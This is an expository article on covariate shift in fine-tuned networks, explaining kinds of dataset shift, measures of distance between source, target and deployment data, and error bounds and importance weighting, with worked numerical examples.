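# Covariate shift in transfer learning and fine-tuning

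## What covariate shift means when a network is fine-tuned

Transfer learning uses what a model has learned from one dataset to improve its performance on another. Fine-tuning is a common form of it, in which a neural network trained on a large, general dataset continues training on examples of the target task, usually with far less data. The network has then been trained on two distributions, and in use it may receive inputs that resemble neither. Covariate shift is a mismatch between such distributions in which the distribution of inputs differs but the right answer for any given input stays the same.

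The two-stage method is now used for much more than image classifiers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes large networks that developers pre-train on massive, diverse datasets and then adapt to particular uses, by supervised fine-tuning among other means. A small image classifier is easier to reason about, though, because its inputs are pictures and its answers come from a short list.

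### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the network's output

Suppose an animal shelter wants software to classify photographs of its arrivals as puppy, adult dog or cat, but its few thousand labelled photographs are too few to train a good network from scratch. It therefore starts from a network that someone else has trained on millions of photographs from the web. That earlier training is called pre-training, the web photographs are the source data, and the resulting network is the pre-trained network, M_S.

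Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers by means of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. All the layers except the last turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), the image's features. These may encode fur texture or the shape of an ear, although nobody specified them and a single number in the list seldom has so tidy a meaning. The last layer takes weighted sums of the features, one for each class:

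z = W h(x) + b

The entries of z are the logits, raw class scores that can have any size and either sign. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for puppy, adult dog and cat give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also always sum to 1 across the available classes, so even a photograph of a chair gets plausible-looking probabilities for puppy, adult dog and cat.

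The shelter can now adapt M_S in two ways. In full fine-tuning, it continues training on its own photographs, the target data, and updates all the weights. If its classes differ from the old ones, it first replaces the last layer with a new one of the right size. The resulting network is the fine-tuned network, M_T. Full fine-tuning changes the features of all images, even though the shelter trains only on its own photographs. In linear probing, the shelter freezes h and trains only a new last layer, W and b, so every image keeps the same features as before.

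### What changes and what stays

Write p(x) for the distribution of the inputs and p(y|x) for the probability that y is the correct label of the input x. Together they make up the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x). Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), use "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. Covariate shift is the special case in which

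p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y|x) = p_use(y|x).

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term for the title of a paper of 2000, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper had in view sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates a researcher observes follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. Statisticians had long studied the general problem as selection bias, and Shimodaira later described covariate shift as only a special form of it, one simple enough to solve cleanly. The solution is to weight each training example by a ratio of densities. If ℓ is the loss on one example, then

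E_use[ℓ] = E_train[ (p_use(x) / p_train(x)) ℓ ].

Because p(y|x) is unchanged, it cancels from the ratio, so computing the weights requires no labels from the new setting, only inputs. But the identity holds only where p_train(x) is above zero. If a certain kind of image never appears in training, there are no examples of it to reweight.

Contributors to the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues differ on whether the weights matter for a flexible model. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey argues that a correct model of p(y|x) remains correct under covariate shift. In his example, a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the lung cancer risk of a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no change. The shift does matter when the model is too simple. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, for instance, the best line depends on where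 the points lie. Masashi Sugiyama replies that very flexible models have large variance, so in practice one must choose among models, including some that are too simple, and an unweighted comparison of them is biased. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, the weights made little difference and did not always help.

A deep network is nearer to the flexible end, but I doubt that many practitioners would rely on that to make covariate shift harmless. Shai Ben-David explains why in his contribution to the volume.

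He calls the covariate-shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts which labelling functions are possible. Suppose every training example has the label 1 and every test example the label 0. If the two sets of inputs do not overlap, one fixed labelling function fits both, so the case meets the definition of covariate shift even though the training examples do not help predict the test labels. Likewise, the shelter's daylight photographs alone do not determine the correct labels for infrared ones. Pre-training presumably supplies part of the missing restriction, since M_T starts from features that already group images in some way, but whether it supplies enough has to be tested.

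Other kinds of shift leave different things fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays | At the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of images | The correct label of a given image | A new camera |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes | What the images of each class look like | Spring brings more puppies |
| Concept shift | The correct label of a given image | Possibly the images themselves | The age limit for "puppy" moves from six months to twelve |
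| Semantic shift | Classes appear that the network lacks | The meaning of the old classes | A fox arrives |

Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, overlaps with covariate shift more than the table suggests. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so a change in class proportions can change p(y|x), but only for ambiguous images. For example, photographs of puppies and cats might be blurry in a particular way equally often, and photographs of adult dogs never. If puppies and cats are equally common, the chance that such a photograph shows a puppy is 0.5. If puppies come to outnumber cats by four to one, the chance is 0.8, so p(y|x) has changed and the shift is not covariate. A sharp photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the class proportions. If every image has one unmistakable label, a change in class proportions alters p(x) but not p(y|x), so the label shift is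 also a covariate shift.

Concept shift and semantic shift often share a name. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) class both as a change in p(y|x). Their example of such a change is a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats, while their example of covariate shift is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training photographs had dogs on grass. Grouping the two shifts together hides a difference in how they can be detected. A detector may flag the fox from its picture, and the network can then decline to classify it. But a new age limit for puppies changes the correct labels without changing the pictures, so only fresh labels can reveal it.

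### Source, target and deployment

Fine-tuning involves three input distributions. The source distribution, D_S, is that of the pre-training data, which here are web photographs. The target distribution, D_T, is that of the fine-tuning data, which here are flash photographs of animals behind kennel bars. The deployment distribution, D_U, is that of the inputs M_T receives in use, and it may differ from D_T.

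The gap between D_S and D_T affects how useful the pre-trained features are to the shelter. The gap between D_T and D_U arises later, when the shelter buys another camera or lends the software to a farm. The gap between D_S and D_U is easy to forget, and it cannot be calculated from the other two. If volunteers begin to send in phone snapshots from sunny lawns, these will be unlike the kennel photographs but much like pictures on the web, so they lie far from D_T and near D_S. Infrared images from a night camera lie far from both. If a distance that obeys the triangle inequality puts D_S and D_T 5 units apart and D_T and D_U 3 units apart, D_S and D_U may be anything from 2 to 8 units apart. A figure for "the shift" therefore means little unless its author says which two distributions it compares.

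"Target" means different things in different fields, which makes the literature harder to follow. In domain adaptation, the target is the new domain, which typically lacks labels and is unfamiliar to a network that has learned only from source labels. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls the training set "source" and the test set "target", whether or not any transfer takes place. Tamang and colleagues use one symbol for both the distribution that supplies labelled data for transfer learning and the distribution of the test data. This amounts to assuming that D_T and D_U are the same, so the notation cannot represent a gap between them.

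Whether an input is "in-distribution" also depends on the model. The kennel photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD) for M_S, meaning unlikely under the distribution of its training data, but in-distribution for M_T, because the shelter used them for fine-tuning. Below, "target" always means D_T, the distribution of the fine-tuning data, and "OOD" always comes with the name of the distribution under which the input is unlikely. An OOD score, a number that a detector computes for each input to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar, should likewise come with the name of the training set that defines what is familiar.

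### When fine-tuning brings new labels

The pre-training data usually has different labels from the fine-tuning data, unlike in the shelter example, where the web photographs could have had the shelter's own three labels. A hospital may take a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with everyday labels such as "teapot", and fine-tune it to read diagnoses off X-rays. The inputs have changed, and one can measure by how much. But covariate shift also requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and that condition is not well posed when the set of possible labels y has changed. People who call this covariate shift are using the term loosely, to mean only the change in p(x).

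Language models are a more extreme case. According to Yang and colleagues, the GPT series learned by predicting the next token (roughly, a word or piece of a word). If a shop then fine-tunes such a model to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the source data have no labels of that kind.

The strict definition can still hold between D_T and D_U. When the hospital replaces its scanner, the images look different but the list of diagnoses stays the same. This is close to textbook covariate shift, no matter how much the X-rays differ from ImageNet images. The definition would no longer hold if the hospital also changed its criteria for a diagnosis.

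Pan and Yang's standard taxonomy of transfer learning has a place for most of this, though fine-tuning sits awkwardly in it. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), define a domain as a feature space together with a distribution p(x), and a task as a label space together with p(y|x). Transfer learning is then any attempt to improve prediction in the target domain with knowledge from the source, where the domains differ or the tasks do. They divide it into three settings:

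- In inductive transfer the target task differs from the source task, and the learner has some labelled target data.
- In transductive transfer the task is the same and the domains differ. There are labelled source data and some unlabelled target data, but no target labels.
- In unsupervised transfer the tasks differ and neither side has labels; the aim is something like clustering.

They class covariate shift as transductive transfer, in the case where the feature space is the same and only p(x) differs. The hospital's fine-tuning is inductive because it has a new task and labelled target data. The shelter's is harder to classify. If the web photographs carry the same three labels, the task is the same and only the inputs differ, as in transductive transfer. But the shelter has labelled target data, which belong to the inductive case.

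Pan and Yang face the same difficulty with TrAdaBoost, an algorithm that reweights source examples so that helpful ones count more and misleading ones less. It assumes that the two domains have the same features and labels but different distributions, and it uses a few labelled target examples. They classify it as inductive transfer. In effect, they classify by whether target labels are available, although their formal definition refers only to a difference in task. Fine-tuning on labelled data is best classified the same way, with a separate note on whether p(y|x) stayed the same, since the category does not indicate this.

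Pan and Yang's inductive setting also includes self-taught learning, which Raina and colleagues proposed. The algorithm learns a set of basis vectors from unlabelled source data, describes each target example in terms of those vectors, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the descriptions. This is close to today's practice of pre-training without labels and then linear probing, except that today's networks are deeper. Pan and Yang note that the basis vectors that suit the source domain may not suit the target.

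### Corrupted images as a nearly pure case

Researchers can create covariate shift without changing the task by adding blur, noise or fog to copies of labelled images and keeping the labels. Storkey calls the general pattern domain shift. The label depends on an underlying x0, but the observed input is x = f(x0), and the map f can change between training and use. His example is two cameras that photograph a similar scene with different gamma settings, which govern how light intensity is converted into pixel values.

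A change of this kind does not automatically preserve p(y|x). If a table of dogs' body lengths switches from inches to centimetres, an entry of 40 now means a small dog instead of a large one, so the same x goes with a different y. This is mostly not a problem for photographs, because a person who didn't know that a picture of a cat had been slightly darkened would still label it a cat. The strict definition therefore very nearly holds for mild corruptions.

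Heavy corruption breaks the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same, because different originals end up looking alike. Suppose 95% of clean photographs with a certain soft outline show cats. After severe blurring, many puppies and adult dogs have the same outline, and the share of cats might drop to half. The stored labels have not changed, but p(cat|x) has gone from 0.95 to 0.5. At the limit, every image is the same grey rectangle, p(y|x) is the proportion of each class, and no classifier can do better than always predicting the most common class.

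When accuracy drops sharply at the highest corruption level, part of the loss may occur because the images no longer contain the information needed to classify them. Better training could not recover that part, but human accuracy on the same images would give a rough estimate of its size. Corruption levels rank mild and heavy blur, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing blur with fog or with the shift from web photographs to X-rays.

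## Measuring how far apart the source and target data are

Comparing different kinds of shift on one scale requires a distance between the source and target distributions, estimated from a sample of each. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways of comparing datasets and sorts them into ten classes. Most of the methods compare only inputs and cannot sensibly use labels. Five measures recur in work on transfer learning: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the classifier two-sample test, the maximum mean discrepancy, the Wasserstein distance and the Fréchet distance.

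All five measures take two sets of inputs, as raw pixels or, more often, as features h(x). Below, P and Q are the two distributions being compared, which may be D_S and D_T or any other pair.

### Five measures on one example

Suppose the images have a single feature, say brightness on some scale. It is normally distributed with variance 1 in both datasets, but its mean is 0 in the source data and 1 in the target data. The two distributions overlap a good deal.

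The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average, over inputs from P, of the log of the ratio between the two densities:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

In the example the log ratio is ((x − 1)² − x²)/2 = 0.5 − x. Since x averages 0 under P, the divergence is 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping P and Q usually changes the divergence, though not in this example. If the two means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.32 nats in one direction and 0.81 in the other. The Jeffreys divergence is symmetric because it adds the divergences in both directions.

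Lack of overlap is a worse problem. If P gives any probability to a region where Q has none, the divergence is infinite, however close the region is to the rest of Q. The densities are also unknown, and their ratio is hard to estimate. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) ran 36 methods on simulated data. Their estimate of the Jeffreys divergence failed in at least some runs of almost every scenario, and in every run of some scenarios, especially with small samples, many variables (here, 50) or large differences between the datasets. A network's feature vector often has hundreds of variables.

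The **classifier two-sample test** needs no densities. One mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell which dataset an input came from, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P and Q are the same, it can do no better than chance. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, traces the theory behind this to the A-distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event in a chosen collection. If the events are those that some family of classifiers can pick out, the A-distance equals

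2(1 − 2·error),

where "error" is the lowest error that any classifier in the family achieves. Nobody knows that minimum in practice, so people substitute the held-out error of the classifier they trained and call the result the proxy A-distance.

The best classifier for the two bell curves puts its threshold halfway between the means, at 0.5. Its accuracy is 69.1%, so its error is 0.309 and the A-distance is about 0.77. A weaker classifier would give a lower A-distance for the same data. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of the shift. An accuracy of 52% on 10,000 held-out inputs is four standard errors above chance, yet the proxy A-distance is only 0.08. Determining whether the shift harms the fine-tuned network requires separate tests.

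The **maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the similarity of inputs within each dataset with their similarity across the two. A kernel k supplies the similarities. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. With this kernel the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. For the two bell curves and a kernel width σ of 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within each dataset and 0.489 between them, so MMD² is 0.18. With σ = 10 it drops to about 0.01, because nearly all pairs now count as similar, and with σ = 0.01 to about 0.003, because hardly any do. An MMD reported without its kernel width therefore means very little.

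The **Wasserstein distance** is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min_π E_π[ ‖x − y‖^p ] )^(1/p)

Here π ranges over the couplings, which are all the ways of pairing up the probability in P with the probability in Q. Sliding every point one unit to the right turns one bell curve into the other with the smallest average squared movement, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is 1. The distance obeys the triangle inequality and stays finite when the distributions do not overlap. But it depends on the scale of the features, so doubling every number in both datasets doubles the distance, while the KL divergence stays the same.

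Computing the distance exactly is also slow, because the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples. For a single feature, though, it is enough to sort both lists of values and pair them in order. With many features, two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, because few points in one have a close match in the other. The distance between two random halves of one dataset can therefore serve as a practical zero.

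The **Fréchet distance** simplifies the problem by fitting a normal distribution to each set of features. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions has a closed form, in which μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal:

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½ )

The bell curves have equal variances, so only the means contribute and the distance is again 1. Many people report d² without taking the root. The Fréchet distance ignores any differences beyond the mean and covariance. Suppose a feature is either −1 or +1, equally often, in one dataset and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, while the true Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.64. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate because it has more than 131,000 distinct entries for 512 features, but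 the shelter has only a few thousand photographs.

The differences between the measures grow as the bell curves move apart.

| Measure | Means 0 and 1 | Means 0 and 10 | Means 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| A-distance (best classifier) | 0.77 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| MMD² (kernel width 1) | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 10 | 100 |

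At a separation of 10, the classifier is already right almost every time, so the A-distance has reached its maximum. This is likely to happen with web photographs and X-rays. A proxy A-distance near 2 would show that they are easy to tell apart, but not whether X-rays are further from web photographs than infrared images are.

No measure did best in every scenario of Stolte and colleagues' 2026 simulations. Some methods were good at detecting changes in the mean, and others at detecting changes in spread or in the correlations between variables. Combinations of four to six methods included a nearly optimal method in 90% to 95% of scenarios. The Wasserstein distance came near the bottom, but mostly because the software could not handle samples of unequal size and the ranking penalised missing results. The simulations measured how reliably each method distinguished different distributions from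 identical ones, which is slightly different from measuring whether its values rank large shifts above small ones.

### A distance that includes the labels

None of these measures uses the classes. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, wanted a distance between labelled datasets that would work even if the two had no classes in common. The difficulty is to say how far "teapot" is from "fracture". Their solution, the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD), represents each class by the inputs that belong to it. With squared distances, the computation goes as follows:

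1. For each class y in each dataset, collect the feature vectors of its examples. Their distribution, α_y, stands for the class.
2. Compute the Wasserstein distance between each class in one dataset and each class in the other.
3. Set the cost of matching a labelled example (x, y) with (x′, y′) to ‖x − x′‖² + W_2²(α_y, α_y′), the squared distance between the examples plus the squared distance between their classes.
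4. Find the coupling of the two datasets with the lowest average cost. The square root of that cost is the OTDD.

Two datasets with identical inputs can have a nonzero OTDD if their labels group the inputs differently. For example, two shelters have the same four photographs, whose single feature takes the values 0, 1, 10 and 11. One shelter sorts the animals by size, into {0, 1} and {10, 11}, and the other sorts them by coat, into {0, 10} and {1, 11}. The plain Wasserstein distance is 0 because the inputs are the same, but the OTDD also includes the distances between classes. Turning {0, 1} into {0, 10} moves one of two points by 9, so the mean squared distance is 81/2 = 40.5. Turning {0, 1} into {1, 11} gives (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. The other size class has the same two values in the opposite order. The optimal coupling matches each photograph with itself, which gives an average of 45.5 and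 an OTDD of √45.5, or about 6.7.

All of that distance comes from the labels. The OTDD therefore does not isolate covariate shift, in which p(y|x) stays the same by definition. A large value could come from differences in the images, the classes or both. For studying covariate shift, it is better to use a distance on the inputs, or at least to report the plain Wasserstein distance beside the OTDD.

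The OTDD also misses some changes in the labels. It represents each class only by its inputs, so class names don't affect it. If one shelter called every cat a dog and every dog a cat, p(y|x) would be completely different, but the OTDD would still be 0. This may help explain a result in Stolte and colleagues' 2026 simulations. Some of the simulations changed only the rule that generated the labels, for instance by flipping the signs of all the coefficients except the intercept, which nearly swaps the two classes. No method that could use labels did well in these cases, though the versions of the OTDD did better than the rest.

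The distance also depends on the choice of features. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi compared several datasets of small images of handwritten characters or clothing. The closest pair was MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, even though MNIST and USPS both contain digits. They also reported that transfer worked better when the distance was smaller.

Computing the distances between classes is the slow part. When the largest class contains a fixed share of the n examples, the worst-case time grows as n⁵ log n. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore replace each class with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, and use the closed-form formula from the Fréchet distance. The time then grows as about n²d + d³ for d features, and the result never exceeds the exact OTDD. Like the Fréchet distance, this approximation cannot distinguish classes with the same mean and covariance.

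### Slicing the computation

Measuring the distance along a single feature requires only sorting, which suggests a faster method. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a random projection to turn every labelled example into one number, compares the two resulting lists, and repeats this with many projections.

The example's features are easy to project: one takes their weighted sum with random weights. The class takes more work. The method applies a random projection to all the examples in the class and then summarises the results by scaled moments, averages of the form

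(1/n_y) Σ (projected value)^λ / λ!

where n_y is the number of examples in the class and the order λ is a random whole number. The division by λ! keeps the high moments from becoming enormous. A further set of random weights, whose squares sum to 1, combines the example's own projection with the moments of its class.

Suppose a class has two examples that project to 1 and 3. Its moment of order 1 is their average, 2. If the method used only this moment, with a weight of 0.8 on the projected example and 0.6 on the moment, the examples would become 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. Once every example in both datasets is a single number, the method can compute the Wasserstein distance between the two lists by sorting them. Nguyen and colleagues used five moments in their experiments and averaged over thousands of projections.

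For L projections, the running time grows as L(n log n + dn), and the number of classes does not affect it. In the paper's tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the competing methods ran out of memory at around 30,000 examples, while the sliced version ran on the full datasets.

The sliced OTDD is approximate because its random projections introduce an error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of projections, L. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many projections. Nguyen and colleagues used 10,000 for comparisons with the exact OTDD on small images, where the two agreed well, but 500,000 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Using so many projections reduces the practical gain. In one experiment, the sliced version took about 53,000 seconds and the exact OTDD about 74,000, although the sliced version processed ten times as many examples.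 The sliced version also has a separate pairing for each projection, so it loses the exact OTDD's single coupling, which shows which classes in one dataset correspond to which in the other. A distance of 0 guarantees that the datasets are identical only if the moments exist and determine the distributions, which a finite set of projections and moments cannot ensure in practice.

### Corruption levels

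Benchmarks of corrupted images commonly grade the severity of each corruption from 1 to 5 instead of measuring its distance from the clean images. The grades give only an order, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as far from the clean images as level 2, and the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5. The slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy at the five levels therefore depends on how the benchmark's designers spaced them.

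Level 3 fog and level 3 noise may not be equally severe, because "level 3" means only the third of five settings for each corruption. Average accuracy over all corruptions at level 3 summarizes performance on that benchmark, but not performance at a fixed amount of shift.

One could instead calibrate the severity levels by how much accuracy a reference network loses. Fog and noise at the same level would then be comparable for that network, but it would be circular to explain the network's errors by the severity of the shift, since those errors were used to define severity.

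Measuring distance in pixels does not solve the problem. Adding 0.1 to every colour value of a 224 by 224 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39 units. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it about as far, ignoring values that hit the ends of the scale. Yet a classifier may cope quite differently with the slightly brighter image and the grainy one. Measuring the distance between the features a network computes for the clean and corrupted images is more informative, but the result then depends on the network.

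### The network that supplies the features

Features can hide a shift or exaggerate it. If h gives day and night photographs the same features, any distance between them computed from h is zero. More generally, Ginsberg points out that if a method first reduces the dimension of the data, and different inputs can have the same reduced form, the method will always miss some shifts. A feature distance therefore measures how far apart two datasets are for a particular network.

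In particle physics, *RINO* (2026) compares two collections of simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, using features from several pre-trained networks. For one type of jet, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the collections, averaged over the features, was 0.055 for the RINO network and at least 0.092 for the others, even though the data were the same. Fine-tuning on one of the collections reduced RINO's distance to 0.043 but increased another network's, possibly because fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. Comparisons between networks also need to account for feature scale, because numerically smaller features by themselves make the Wasserstein distance smaller.

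For the shelter, this means stating whether the features came from M_S or M_T. The distance between D_S and D_T stays the same under linear probing, which freezes h, but full fine-tuning can change it. Before fine-tuning, only the features of M_S are available for judging a pre-trained network. A separate, fixed network can instead supply the features used to measure distance for several models. *SOTAlign* (2026), for instance, measures a sliced Wasserstein distance on features from DINOv3 for images and NV-Embed-v2 for text. But the separate network's features may not reflect differences that affect M_T.

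The choice of measure matters as much for text. One option is to compare the frequencies of short word sequences. Another is MAUVE, which turns passages into features, sorts them into clusters, and compares how often each dataset falls into each cluster. Its score runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) used both, along with a classifier two-sample test, to compare a specialised domain with a reference corpus, and checked whether the results correlated with the gain from pre-training on the fine-tuning data. The classifier test's correlation with that gain was +0.90 in one of the paper's two experiments and −0.98 in the other. Because the correlation changed sign, the test cannot serve as a general indicator of when to pre-train on the fine-tuning data, even if it separates the datasets correctly in both experiments.

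A model's features can reveal a shift that is easy to miss when reading the data. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) examined Sentiment140, a collection of tweets for training and testing classifiers of positive and negative sentiment. The 1.6 million training tweets originally contained emoticons, which the dataset's creators used as labels and then removed from the text. The 359 test tweets mention chosen subjects, and people labelled them by hand. Both sets consist of short informal messages, but they come from different populations.

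Vargas and colleagues ran tweets from both sets through six pre-trained language models and took the features from the last hidden layer. They used principal component analysis to reduce these features to the two directions of greatest variation, then plotted the density of each set. The sets separated visibly in five of the six models, clearly in GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B, and with more overlap in RoBERTa-base and Falcon 1B.

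If the features have different distributions, the tweets must too, since the same network processed both. But overlapping plots would not show that the tweets were alike, because the difference could lie in the directions that the analysis discarded. Vargas and colleagues present the method as qualitative, not as a statistical test. They suggest that larger models separate the sets better, but the models also differ in training data, and six models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training data.

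They then checked whether the shift affected fine-tuning. GPT-2 reached 84.1% on the test tweets after full fine-tuning on 20,000 training tweets. A linear probe trained on 300 of the test tweets reached 86.3% on the remaining 59. These results differ in both method and data, so they do not show that linear probing is better in general. A more informative comparison adds full fine-tuning on the training tweets before the same linear probe. This reached 84.7%, below the probe alone, so the extra feature learning at least did not help. Covariate shift may not be the whole reason, since the label from an emoticon can differ from a human judge's label for the same tweet, which would be a change in p(y|x).

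### When the pre-training data are undisclosed

Measuring any distance from D_S requires a sample of the source data, which developers of large models often do not publish. One remedy is to use a stand-in, such as an open collection of web text or images. The result is then a distance from the stand-in, and its relevance depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real source data. Repeating the measurement with several stand-ins would show whether the ranking of the target datasets depends on which one is used.

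Another approach dispenses with the source data and examines how M_S responds to the target data. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, call such methods source-free and distinguish them from source-dependent methods, which can compare the two datasets directly. Four examples from their survey illustrate the range:

- LEEP applies the pre-trained network's old classifier to the target images. From the results it estimates how often each old class goes with each new one, perhaps that images classified as "beagle" are usually adult dogs at the shelter. It then scores how well these associations predict the target labels.
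- LogME fits a linear model from the pre-trained features to the target labels and computes how strongly the data support such a model. It does not need the old classifier.
- The H-score is high when the features of different classes lie far apart and the features are not redundant. It becomes less accurate when there are many features.
- ETran includes an energy score, computed from the network, that estimates whether the target inputs are in-distribution for M_S.

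Only the energy score comes close to measuring how far D_T is from D_S. The other three scores estimate how useful M_S will be, which also depends on its architecture, its training and the difficulty of the new task. A network can score well on data far from its source data if its features happen to separate the new classes.

The scores are also unstable. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which Agostinelli and colleagues tried 715,000 variations of experimental set-up and found that small changes could alter which score performed best. Chaves and colleagues tested seven scores on three medical applications and found none consistently reliable. With only a few candidate networks, fine-tuning each on a small part of the target data may be a better use of time.

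Even if the source data is secret, the shelter can still measure the distance between D_T and D_U, because it has its own fine-tuning photographs and can collect new ones from deployment. It can calculate this distance in the features of either M_S or M_T. The study of Sentiment140 made a similar measurement between two sets of tweets, for which it needed the pre-trained models but not their training text.

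## How source-target shift relates to errors on the target data

The shelter would measure the distance between web and kennel photographs mainly to predict how many mistakes the fine-tuned network will make on the kennel photographs. A larger distance tends to go with more mistakes or less benefit from pre-training, but the same distance can accompany very different error rates. The benefit of pre-training also depends on the number of labelled target examples.

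### A bound for an unchanged network

The best-known theoretical result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who gave its standard form in 2010. Let H be a family of classifiers, such as all the networks that one architecture can produce, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on source and target data. Then every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

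The first term on the right is the same classifier's error rate on source data. The second is half the HΔH-divergence, a form of the A-distance in which the events are disagreements between classifiers. Half the divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large if the two domains need different classifiers, for instance because two shelters set different age limits for "puppy".

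To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target data exceeds their rate on source data by at most half the divergence. On source data, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

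For the earlier bell curves with means 0 and 1, suppose H contains the classifiers that give one label to the left of a threshold and the other label to the right. Two such classifiers disagree between their thresholds, and half the divergence is 0.38. Suppose also that a true threshold determines every label, so that λ is 0, and that h is wrong on 5% of source inputs. The bound then allows a target error of up to 43%. If the true threshold is 0 and h uses 0.126, the target error is 3%. If the true threshold is 1.645 and h gives every input the left-hand label, the target error is 26%. Both cases have strictly covariate shift, the same divergence and the same source error. The target errors differ because in the second case h makes its mistakes where target inputs are common.

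In *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) call bounds of this type very pessimistic because the divergence captures only the worst case. When the means are 10 apart, half the divergence is almost 1, so the bound permits any error rate. Nobody can estimate the best joint error without target labels, and it may be above zero even under covariate shift, because H may contain no classifier that fits both domains.

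The bound suits a network that is trained on the source and applied to the target without further training. If the shelter used M_S unchanged, it could measure the source error on web photographs and add an estimate of the divergence. M_T can also take the place of h if the classes are the same, but the first term is then M_T's error on web photographs, which may have risen during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the bound while lowering the error on kennel photographs. If fine-tuning introduced new classes, M_T has no source error to measure. The bound also has no term for the number of target examples, although fine-tuning adds these examples to the training.

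### The cost of reweighting source data

Reweighting source examples by w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), known as importance weighting, corrects for covariate shift without target labels. The cost is that a few examples may carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / E_S[w²],

where the approximation uses the fact that the weights average 1 on source data. With equal weights, n examples count as n. If one example has nearly all the weight, they count as one.

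If the source and target are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and δ, respectively, the weight is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and the average of its square under the source distribution is exp(δ²). The effective sample size is therefore exp(−δ²) times the actual sample size.

| Shift in the mean | Share that remains | Out of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
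| 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1 |

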